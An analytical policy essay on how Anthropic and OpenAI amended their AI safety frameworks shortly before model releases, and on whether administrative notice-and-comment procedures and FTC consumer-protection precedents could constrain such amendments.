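On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its policy to exclude employees with access to the model weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but its policy required the same protections if it could not rule this out, and it could not. The ASL-3 security standard therefore applied to the model under both the old and new versions of the policy.

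Anthropic might have met the old wording anyway if all its planned controls against those employees were working by May 2025. In October 2024, it had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that would end standing high-privilege access to the weights and allow only temporary access. Each grant of access would require a hardware authentication device, a stated justification and approval from an employee. But under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to argue in a written Safeguards Report that its controls were sufficient. Under the new footnote, it no longer had to make that argument about the insiders who are hardest to stop.

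If Anthropic had fallen short of the standard, its policy would have allowed it to use interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, provided that they gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measure did, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights. It also could not have trained models of equal or greater capability until it met the standard.

Anthropic must have known that a model needing the standard was close. The two officers who propose amendments also had to decide whether the Safeguards Report was adequate. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the officers knew, or feared, that the controls did not meet the standard as previously worded.

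On its policy page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and said that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. That may be right, but the argument does not rest on anything Anthropic learned in the spring of 2025. It could have made the same argument in March, when it published version 2.1 with the broader promise. The most likely reason for the delay is that somebody compared the promise with the controls as the launch approached and found either a gap or a claim that would be hard to prove.

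Of the four cases, this one most strongly suggests evasion. The new text clearly requires less, and Anthropic knew it was about to apply the standard for the first time. It is unknown whether the controls would have passed under version 2.1, which Anthropic could settle with a brief statement.

### OpenAI's new framework and o3

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 one day after publishing its second Preparedness Framework. In the o3 system card, OpenAI applied the new framework and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in any of the three categories it now tracked: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

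Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would also have had to score o3 for persuasion, and a high score after safeguards would have blocked the release. A high score was possible because o3 was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, but there is no published evidence of one. The old rule would probably have required OpenAI to run another test and report the result, but not to stop the release.

OpenAI's explanation was that it now tracks only risks that meet five criteria, which its announcement listed as "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". An influence campaign that builds over months, and that platforms can disrupt, seems to fit the last criterion poorly. The criteria are general enough that OpenAI could have written them without o3 in mind, and it also used them to sort several other risks.

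The one-day gap between the announcements of the new framework and o3 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI seems to have wanted o3 to be the first release under the framework, which is a sensible way to introduce new capability levels, new categories and a new type of report on safeguards. A rewrite on this scale presumably also took much longer than the final preparations for one launch. The dates therefore suggest that OpenAI coordinated the two announcements, but we can learn little from them about why it dropped persuasion.

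### The novel-weapons threshold and Claude Mythos 5

In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that helps create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. According to the company's changelog, the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

Under the new wording, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the bottleneck for such weapons. The test is whether a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programs could use the model to do everything from designing the weapon to spreading it, without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred. The weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

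Fourteen days later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but concluded that it did not cross the threshold. These statements are consistent only if the threshold requires more than significant help. For example, a model could save an expert team months of work but still be unable to replace a specialist the team lacks.

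Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy summarized the equivalent threshold as an ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. A reader with only that summary might well conclude that Mythos 5 crossed it. But the detailed definition in the appendix was stricter. The model had to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons program. This is close to the idea of replacing a top specialist, so version 3.3 may have written into the threshold what Anthropic had meant by it for a year.

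Whether the change from version 3.2 to version 3.3 mattered for Mythos 5 depends on what version 3.2 required. If it required only significant help to a capable team, it would probably have bound Anthropic, whereas version 3.3 did not. If it already required something close to replacing the specialist, the revision made little difference. Anthropic presumably had some test results for the model by late May, since it published the system card two weeks later, so it could not easily claim to have had no idea whether the model met the threshold.

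Anthropic had less motive to amend its policy before the release than it had in 2025. Under version 2.2, it expected a model that crossed the equivalent threshold to need ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet defined. Under version 3, it plans only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to identify the most worrying routes to the weapons covered by the threshold and advise policymakers on them. The much more demanding security standard is now a recommendation to the industry. Crossing the threshold would have embarrassed Anthropic and meant some extra work, but under the policy it would not necessarily have delayed the release.

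### The automated-research threshold and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 sixteen days after version 3.4 of its safety policy made the threshold for automated AI research harder to cross. The release matters less here than in the other cases because the disputed part of the threshold concerns the pace of Anthropic's progress across several models. Anthropic could have crossed it when no release was planned, and releasing Opus 5 did not necessarily bring the company closer to it. The August risk report, which covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, is therefore better evidence of whether the threshold was crossed than a single model's system card.

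Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold in that report, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration.

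METR reached that view under the new wording, which set a threshold that was harder to cross. If Anthropic had plausibly crossed the new threshold by July 15, it had at least as plausibly crossed the old one a week earlier. But a factor of 1.97 is so close to 2 that small choices about the data could decide whether either threshold was crossed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's wider assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

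The estimates are so uncertain that it's hard to argue Anthropic knew in early July that the old text bound it. The company's own estimates seem to have been lower. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also admitted to investors that it had once missed a significant acceleration, which makes deliberate evasion less likely.

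Anthropic's explanation for the July change also concerned a situation it does not appear to have been in, that of constant or slowing progress. METR found that progress was speeding up, so excluding such cases would not have helped Anthropic. The tougher baseline, measured over at least three model generations, and the requirement that further acceleration be likely could both have helped, but Anthropic's changelog does not give a separate reason for either.

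### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

Anthropic eventually concluded that it had met the revised threshold. On November 10, in the second amendment to its prospectus, as quoted by Zinner, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". News reports later that month described this as Anthropic activating part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, attributes this description to the Financial Times and dates the news to the day before Anthropic's stock market listing.

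"Activated" overstates what Anthropic claimed in the filing, because it suggests that the company switched on a set of safeguards, as it did for Opus 4. Anthropic based the finding partly on progress it expected, and it was still "evaluating the implications". It also dropped the previous filing's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

One day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to find the threshold met based on progress it expects. But if expected progress is the only basis for that finding, Anthropic could argue that no released model yet triggers its duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report.

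ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a November 5 post by Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer. In the post, he promised a report within weeks on how fast AI is progressing inside the company and where it stands against the scaling policy.

The declaration came only four months after the July revision, but it is weaker evidence of good faith than that timing suggests. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose such a fact in its prospectus, and it may not mind investors knowing. According to Techkoll, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute claims that Anthropic presents AI that can build itself as its competitive advantage when it talks to potential investors. If he is right, meeting the threshold was partly good news for the listing.

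### OpenAI's rewrite and Astra

In 2026, OpenAI released a model that had reached a trigger in its Preparedness Framework without first publishing the amendment it had said it expected to make. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model would reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, it announced its rewrite of the framework. It rated Astra Critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later.

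OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. If the new text had appeared in the last two weeks of August, the short gap would therefore have been a sign that the company was following its plan, even though the text would have looked like another suspiciously timed amendment.

OpenAI has described its practices in online posts since then, but apparently has not published a new framework. It has also released GPT-6 Cyber and, according to a headline on Techkoll, GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The April 2025 framework seems to have been in force for all of these releases.

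OpenAI's formal requirements are therefore as strict as before. For a model at the Critical level, the company must still have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development as well as after release.

In practice OpenAI became more cautious, at least for a time. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. When it released Astra, it said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. But these decisions applied to particular models and training runs. OpenAI could reverse them without an amendment, and the framework does not require it to repeat them for the next Critical model.

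The rewrite could still lower requirements. For example, OpenAI might define the Critical standard as whatever it did for Astra, even if the Safety Advisory Group would have asked for more under the 2025 wording. Outsiders could judge that amendment more easily than any of Anthropic's. OpenAI has publicly rated two models Critical under the existing text, so it could not plausibly claim that the old rule did not apply or that it did not know the rule applied. Critics would only have to compare the two versions to see whether the new one required less.

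## Advance notice and public comment

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic published a new Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The policy bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. It took effect on November 12, which gave users 35 days' notice. They had 31 days for the previous revision, which the company announced in Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* in August 2025. The scaling policy, by contrast, can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. Version 3.0 did, so the public had no advance notice that Anthropic was dropping its promise to pause.

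Part of this difference has a good reason. The Usage Policy binds Anthropic's users, since Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make it part of their contract. Anthropic can suspend people who break it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a business with a chatbot built on Claude may be at risk from its own customers' conduct, and advises it to check its own terms of use, which takes time. The 35 days gave users time to comply or move to another provider, but Anthropic didn't promise to reconsider anything they objected to.

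The scaling policy mainly binds Anthropic, which wrote it and needs no notice of changes, but notice would help other people. Researchers could test a new threshold against known cases, employees and customers could decide whether they still trusted the policy, and critics could object before the board voted. For critics, getting notice before the vote matters more than the length of the notice period. If a board approves a change on March 1, publishes it on March 2 and puts it into effect on April 1, outsiders get 30 days' notice of a decision the directors have already made.

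### How US agencies make rules

American regulators have worked with this problem since 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency that wants to adopt a binding rule usually has to go through six steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agency publishes the text it has in mind, or a description of the issues, and cites its legal authority.
2. **Comment period.** Anyone may send in facts and arguments. The Act sets no minimum time, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.
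3. **Response.** The agency must consider and answer the significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. It doesn't have to agree with them.
4. **Final rule.** The agency publishes the final text with its reasons. If the text differs from the proposal in ways that commenters couldn't have anticipated, the agency has to ask for comments again.
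5. **Delayed effect.** The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.
6. **Court review.** People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court can set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The delay in step 5, like Anthropic's 35 days, is meant to give people time to comply. The Act therefore exempts rules that relax a restriction. A safety framework would need to do the opposite, because outsiders have the most reason to examine a change that relaxes a restriction.

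A delay before a change takes effect also gives people time to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* describes how new presidents often postpone rules issued late in their predecessors' terms that have not yet taken effect, so that their own officials can review them. At Anthropic, a gap between approval and effect could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust time to replace one of the directors it selects who had voted for a weaker policy, and to ask the board to reconsider the change.

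Agencies can skip the proposal and the comments if they have "good cause" to find those steps impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They must publish that finding and their reasons with the rule. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, often orders urgent aircraft inspections this way and asks for comments afterwards.

The exception is easy to overuse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them, most often by claiming good cause. In its sample of 123 such rules, agencies asked for comments on 77 after issuing them, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those.

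### Reversing a rule

An agency must usually follow these steps even if it calls a change a repeal. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies must amend or repeal a rule by the same procedure they used to issue it, and Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) gives this as the general principle.

The agency nevertheless won that case. In 2006 the Department of Labor said that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed itself without asking for comments. Both positions were interpretive rules, which explain what an agency thinks existing law means. The Department of Labor (2014) noted in its brief that the Act exempts such rules from notice and comment. The Court agreed that because the department didn't need notice and comment to issue an interpretation, it didn't need them to withdraw one.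 *Administrative Law Leading Case*, a Harvard Law Review commentary, connects this to an earlier holding that judges can't require more procedure from agencies than the Act does.

The ruling suggests two cautions for anyone borrowing the procedure. Anthropic adopted its first scaling policy without a public comment period, so a promise to amend it by "the same procedure" would not give outsiders a chance to comment. A company could also avoid a comment period by reinterpreting a rule instead of amending it, as when the Responsible Scaling Officer picks a different baseline for the research threshold. Federal agencies can also reinterpret rules without a comment period, but they have to publish interpretations that apply generally.

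Courts also look at the reasons for a reversal. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, a rule it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Carmakers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts, most of which people could detach. Four years later, the department's highway safety agency concluded that the rule might therefore do little good and rescinded it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the rescission was arbitrary because the agency had not even considered requiring airbags instead.

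In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a dispute about swearing on television, the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy needs good reasons for the new policy and must believe it is better, but doesn't have to prove that it is. The agency has to explain more if it now contradicts its own earlier findings, or if the old policy created "serious reliance interests" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service).

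### A version for safety frameworks

A developer could adopt a simpler form of this procedure in its amendment clause:

1. The company publishes a draft, a redline, its reasons and the main alternatives it rejected. The old text stays in force.
2. Anyone may comment for 30 days, and the company publishes the comments.
3. Within the next 14 days, the company answers every comment that would justify a change if it were correct. The directors read the comments and answers before they vote.
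4. If the directors want something that readers couldn't have expected from the draft, the company publishes the new wording for another round.
5. The company publishes the approved text at least 14 days before it takes effect.
6. In an emergency, the board may act at once if it publishes the reason. It then takes comments, answers them and votes again within 90 days.

An ordinary amendment would take 58 days. The company could correct typos without following the procedure, but it could not change a threshold, a safeguard or the people who check its decisions that way. The GAO found that agencies that ask for comments after acting may never respond to them. The deadline for a second vote in an emergency addresses this problem.

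At Anthropic, the trustees would also receive the comments before the board consulted them, so they would have free technical advice from people who don't work for the company.

Anthropic already has a similar practice for its risk reports. When it sends a report to outside reviewers, it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and it says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust do theirs. It makes no comparable promise about changes to the policy that governs those reports.

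### Version 3.0 as a draft

Suppose Anthropic had followed this procedure for version 3.0 and published the text on February 24, 2026, as a draft. Comments would have closed on March 26, the board would have voted by April 9, and the new policy would have taken effect on April 23. Outsiders could have raised at least four points by the March deadline:

| Question | What happened without a comment period |
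|---|---|
| Does the research threshold refer to the rate of progress or to researchers' productivity? | Anthropic chose the rate of progress in version 3.1, effective April 2 |
| Can Anthropic still pause in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover? | Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it can |
| Why drop the promise to pause now? | Anthropic published its general reasons on the day of the change |
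| What about people who relied on that promise? | Critics raised this after the new text was in force |

The first two are drafting problems that a comment period would probably have fixed before the policy took effect. Anthropic found and corrected them within 37 days anyway, so the gain would have been modest.

The third is closer to the airbag case. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. But it concedes in the policy's introduction that this situation "has not yet arisen". A commenter could have asked why Anthropic didn't keep the promise until the situation arose, or add a narrow exception and require itself to announce each use. Anthropic could have replied, as Williams and Freund do, that a company should be honest about promises it won't keep. Under the procedure above, it would have had to answer before the directors voted.

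Mowshowitz made the fourth point on April 1, arguing that people had relied on the old promises and that abandoning them made future trust and coordination harder, both between labs and with governments. He also credited Anthropic for announcing that it wouldn't keep the promises instead of simply breaking them. His post came 36 days after the release, too late for a 30-day comment period, though he might well have written faster with a deadline. A 45-day period seems more reasonable for a complete rewrite.

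Advance notice and public comment would probably not have saved the promise to pause, because Anthropic's reasons concerned its whole strategy and it had presumably heard the obvious objections. But the company would have remained bound by version 2.2 until late April. That version included the threshold for automating entry-level research, and Anthropic had just struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. If another model had clearly crossed it in March, Anthropic would have had to meet requirements that it was publicly proposing to abolish. Critics would see this as a reason to require a waiting period, though the company would consider it a serious drawback.

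### Private bodies that ask for comments

Some private organizations already give public notice and take comments before changing their rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It must file most rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which publishes them for comment, usually for 21 days. If FINRA has already received comments on a proposal, it must summarize them in the filing and respond in detail to the significant issues. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or review it further, and it can extend the whole process to at most 240 days. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

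FINRA's procedure works partly because the SEC can reject its proposals, while standards bodies rely more on their own rules. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organizations that write voluntary standards for products such as ladders and electrical equipment. These organizations must open each draft to public review for 30 to 60 days, depending on how easily people can obtain the text. They must also try to resolve objections, tell objectors in writing what they decided and why, and offer an appeal. The committee sees any unresolved objections before its vote becomes final, so members can change their votes.

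Facebook is a closer parallel, because it was one company changing its own policies. From 2009 it invited users to comment on proposed changes to its main terms. If more than 7,000 people commented, it held a vote, which was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. About 669,000 people voted, 88% of them against. But Facebook had a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes, and the company went ahead, as its rules allowed.

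A safety framework doesn't need that kind of vote, and very few people would take part in one. But Anthropic or OpenAI could similarly use a comment procedure one last time to abolish the procedure itself. Users would at least know beforehand.

### Delay

Critics of rulemaking usually complain that it takes years. The 16 federal rules that the GAO studied in 2009 took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. Workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. An AI developer's safety framework would be useless if it took four years to amend.

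However, the comment period takes only a month or two of that time. Agencies also spend time on scientific studies, cost estimates, White House review and preparation for lawsuits, and a company could skip most of these. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, who study rulemaking, found in 2010 that the evidence for procedures causing serious delays was mixed and fairly weak.

Even a 58-day comment period would have changed how Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026. It issued versions 3.1 to 3.4 within 134 days of version 3.0, which is enough time for only two full comment periods. It would have had to combine some of these revisions, run overlapping comment periods or claim an emergency. Combining them seems fine for most of the changes. For example, the July rule on who reads unredacted risk reports could have waited a few weeks.

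### Capture by rivals and lobbyists

Comments influence regulators, but some commenters have more influence than others. In a 2006 study of about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, the Yackees found that business commenters influenced the final text and other commenters did not. The GAO found that agencies that responded to comments often changed their rules as a result. Neither study reliably shows how often comments change rules overall, partly because an agency may settle the important questions with interested groups before it publishes a proposal.

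Interested parties would comment on a developer's draft too. Biotechnology companies might ask for looser filters on biology questions. A rival might urge Anthropic to keep an expensive safeguard that the rival doesn't have, or praise a weak one it wants to copy. But large customers and investors can already lobby Anthropic in private. If the company published all the comments, with the commenters' names and financial interests, outsiders could compare the requests with the final text.

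Counting comments would be a mistake because many can be fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models have made such campaigns much cheaper. Anthropic's new Usage Policy forbids using Claude to run fake personas, but campaigners could use another model. If developers had to answer each argument regardless of how many people made it, nobody would have a reason to send the same one repeatedly.

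Companies that want a committee to review the comments could also borrow a protection from ANSI's rules, under which no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee.

### Security details

Publishing the full reasons for a policy change may help an attacker. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025 so that it no longer covered insiders with access to model weights, a full explanation might have revealed how many employees had access and which controls applied to them.

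Publishing the proposed wording is less of a problem, because the company publishes the final wording anyway. Thieves would have learned from a draft a month earlier that Anthropic planned to exclude these insiders, but the stronger promise would still have applied during that month. The company could withhold the sensitive evidence and publish the rest. It already does this with risk reports, which it may redact to protect the public, trade secrets or people's privacy, or to comply with the law.

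Under Anthropic's rules for risk reports, outside reviewers receive nearly the whole text and may publish criticism, including criticism of the redactions, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The same reviewers could read the confidential case for an amendment, including the withheld evidence, and tell the public whether it supported the change.

### No court to enforce an answer

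An agency answers comments carefully because a judge may later read its answers. Nobody could sue Anthropic under the Administrative Procedure Act for ignoring a researcher's comment, and a company could reply politely to every objection without addressing its substance.

Some outside enforcement might still be possible. If the comment procedure were part of a framework that California's SB 53 covers, skipping it could breach the duty to comply with that framework. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year, which would suit a comment rule well. A reviewer could check whether the draft was public for 30 days, whether the directors received the comments before voting, and how many of the significant comments the company answered.

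The reviewer couldn't make the company write better answers, but each answer would be public alongside the comment that prompted it. Readers could see when the company had avoided a question, and the trustees could ask about it before the vote.

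## Changing a promise after people have relied on it

American consumer law, unlike the Administrative Procedure Act, applies to private companies. It limits how they may change certain promises after customers have relied on them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this law and has developed these limits mainly in cases about privacy policies.

Those cases depend on whether a change is retroactive. A retroactive change applies new terms to something people gave the company under the old ones, while a prospective change applies only to what they give it later. Suppose a shop promises never to sell its customers' addresses, then drops the promise on June 1. The change is prospective if the shop sells only the addresses of people who first order after that date, and retroactive if it also sells addresses it already had, which customers can't take back.

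Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something material. Materiality here depends on customers' decisions rather than investors'. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) defines a material practice as one "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A company can therefore act unfairly even if its rewritten privacy policy accurately describes its new practices.

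### Gateway Learning, 2004

Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, promised in its 2001 privacy policy not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and not to give anyone information about children under 13. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories in April 2003, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On June 20 it revised the policy to allow some of this sharing, and it kept renting out data collected before the change until about July 1.

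The FTC made three charges. It said Gateway's original promises were false because Gateway had rented out the data anyway. It also said that applying the June policy to data Gateway had collected earlier was unfair. Finally, Gateway had promised in the policy's amendment clause to notify customers of material changes and let them opt out. The FTC called this promise false too, because Gateway had posted the new text without indicating that anything had changed.

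Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, summed up the principle in the agency's announcement: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The injury was modest, consisting of unwanted mail and telemarketing calls according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004). Gateway gave up its earnings from the rentals, which were only $4,608. It also agreed to get customers' express consent before sharing the old data or applying any future material change to data it already held. This was stricter than Gateway's own clause, which had offered only an opt-out.

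### Facebook, 2011–2012

In November 2009, Facebook changed its privacy policy to classify some profile information as "publicly available", and in December it began overriding users' existing settings. Until then, users could hide their friend lists. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc.* (2012).

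Facebook took users through a series of screens that promised "more control" and offered to keep their old settings. The FTC called this deceptive because the screens didn't adequately disclose that some of those settings would stop working. The FTC also called Facebook's conduct unfair because it applied the change, without users' informed consent, to information it had already collected. The alleged harms were more serious than in Gateway's case. Employers or governments might learn a user's political views or sexual orientation, and unwelcome contacts might work out roughly where a user lived.

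Facebook settled with the FTC in November 2011, and the order became final in August 2012. Facebook had to give clear notice and get users' express consent before sharing their existing information in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. It also had to run a privacy program and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the order, about 9% of the company's $55.8 billion in revenue the previous year (FTC, 2019).

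### 1Health.io, 2023

1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, sold DNA tests and promised to share customers' personal information only in limited circumstances, such as with their doctors or the laboratories that analyzed their samples. But the company reserved the right to change its policy "at any time" and treated continued use of the service as agreement to the new terms. In 2020, it revised the policy to allow sharing with supermarket chains and supplement makers, among others, and applied the change to existing customers without contacting them.

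The company had not yet shared any data under the broader terms, though it could have started at any time without further notice. The FTC's *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc* still alleged that the change was unfair, because unauthorized access to health and genetic information can lead to discrimination and economic or reputational injury.

In the settlement, which also covered serious security failures, 1Health paid $75,000 and agreed to get customers' express consent before disclosing their health data to third parties. The FTC's order requires the company to explain the disclosure separately from any privacy policy or terms of service. A company that buys 1Health's data as part of a larger purchase must follow the policy in force when 1Health collected it, unless the customer agrees to a material change.

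The case is useful to critics of AI developers because the FTC brought the charge even though the company had reserved the right to change its policy and had not shared any data. The law firm WilmerHale (2023) saw the case as part of an expansion of the FTC's authority, in which the agency was calling more of the practices it disliked "unfair".

All three companies settled, so no court ruled on these theories. Each order bound only the company that signed it. The FTC (2004) explained in a letter about the Gateway case that its order didn't interpret or alter the separate privacy law for financial institutions.

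### The 2024 warning to AI companies

The FTC applied the same reasoning to AI in a blog post on February 13, 2024, *AI (and other) Companies*. The agency warned that a company might break the law if it began using customers' data to train AI and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms, as quoted by Mondaq.

The post was about data, so it doesn't settle how the law treats a promise to test a model or limit its abilities. It is also weak authority because it doesn't bind companies or courts, and the agency can withdraw it without asking for public comment. Withdrawing it would signal different enforcement priorities but would not change Section 5.

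### Whether a safety framework fits

A safety framework resembles a privacy policy in that both are public documents in which a company describes limits on its own conduct. The FTC would probably find it easy to treat a clear statement in a framework as a representation, especially if the company repeated it in its advertising. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document," but that would not be a complete defense, since 1Health had also reserved the right to change its policy.

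The FTC could also object to the overall impression a framework gave. The 1Health order required disclosures to be "difficult to miss", and the footnote containing the exception to Anthropic's old pause commitment would not meet that standard. This objection would apply to the old text, and it would count in Anthropic's favor that it dropped the promise openly in version 3.0.

The Gateway case suggests that an amendment clause can itself be a promise to consumers. If Anthropic changed its scaling policy without board approval, or OpenAI skipped the Safety Advisory Group's review, the company would have misdescribed how it makes changes. Anthropic's changelog for version 3.1 left out an edit, but this is a milder example because the edit appeared in the redline, while Gateway gave its customers no indication of what had changed.

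Materiality is a more serious problem. Someone who gives a company their DNA has an obvious reason to care who will see it. A subscriber who uses Claude to write emails may never have heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and might not cancel if Anthropic raised a threshold for automated AI research. Some customers choose a developer for its safety reputation, but that reputation may have little to do with any particular clause. The agency would have a stronger case if the company's salespeople had used the promise to win contracts, or if a survey showed that customers would have paid less without it.

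It is also hard to identify who was injured. In the 1Health case, the FTC could point to specific people whose genetic data the company held. But a safety framework mainly protects the public from unlikely catastrophes, and most of the people at risk have no contract with the developer. They can't avoid the danger by canceling a subscription, which helps to show unfairness, but the FTC would also have to show that the change was *likely* to cause substantial injury. An amendment that raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2% may be very bad policy without making injury likely in the ordinary sense.

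The weakest part of the comparison with privacy policies is finding an equivalent for data already collected. Customers have usually given a developer money, confidential information, or time spent building on its models. If they did so partly because of a safety promise and can't easily recover what they gave, weakening the promise affects them much as a new privacy policy affects data collected under the old one. Employees may have taken jobs at Anthropic because of its promise to pause, and other labs and governments may also have relied on that promise, but consumer law is meant to protect customers.

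### A weaker rule for future models

Suppose a developer promises that outsiders will test every model for dangerous biological abilities before release. In March it announces that models released from June onward will need only internal tests. It keeps the old safeguards on its existing model and stops advertising outside testing.

This is mostly a prospective change, and the FTC's past cases give the agency little basis for objecting to it. Gateway could set new terms for data it had not yet collected, as long as it described them truthfully. People who dislike the developer's new rule can choose another product. The developer would face more legal risk if it kept advertising the old promise, or if it told customers that the change improved safety when it knew otherwise.

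Some customers might still have a complaint. Suppose a subscriber paid $240 in January for a year's access, and in June the company replaces the old model with one that outsiders haven't tested. She bought her remaining seven months under a promise that doesn't cover the new model. The company could resolve the complaint fairly cheaply by keeping the old model available through December or refunding $140.

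Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy looks mainly prospective by this standard. The promise to pause mattered most for models the company had not yet built, and Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections for models that cross the existing weapons threshold. People who feel Anthropic broke its word to them may have a fair moral complaint, but it doesn't fit the FTC's approach to old data.

### A weaker rule for a model already in use

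A small accounting firm spends $40,000 connecting an AI agent to its clients' tax records. It chooses the agent because the developer promises that a second AI system will check every action the agent takes. Six months later, the developer cuts the checks to one action in ten to save money and edits its framework without telling customers.

This is much closer to Gateway. The firm relied on a specific promise, can't recover the cost of the setup, and can't avoid a risk it doesn't know about. If the agent sends tax records to a stranger, the firm's clients suffer an ordinary consumer injury. A remedy modeled on the privacy cases would also work, requiring the developer to keep checking every action until the firm had received clear notice of the change and agreed to it.

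That remedy would work badly if the safeguard protected someone other than the customer. Suppose the developer instead loosens the filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology. Most customers lose nothing, and some get better answers. If the FTC required their consent, legitimate researchers would gladly agree, and so would anyone planning an attack, but the people in danger would not be asked. To protect them, the agency would have to order the developer to keep the filter for everyone, which would mean deciding for itself whether the filter's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

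A strict rule against retroactive changes would also get in the way of routine maintenance. Developers may need to replace a filter within hours of learning about a new jailbreak, and they can't ask every customer first. The rule would have to cover only changes that weaken protection, and the FTC, like anyone else, would find it hard to judge whether a complicated change does that.

### The inquiry into AI developers

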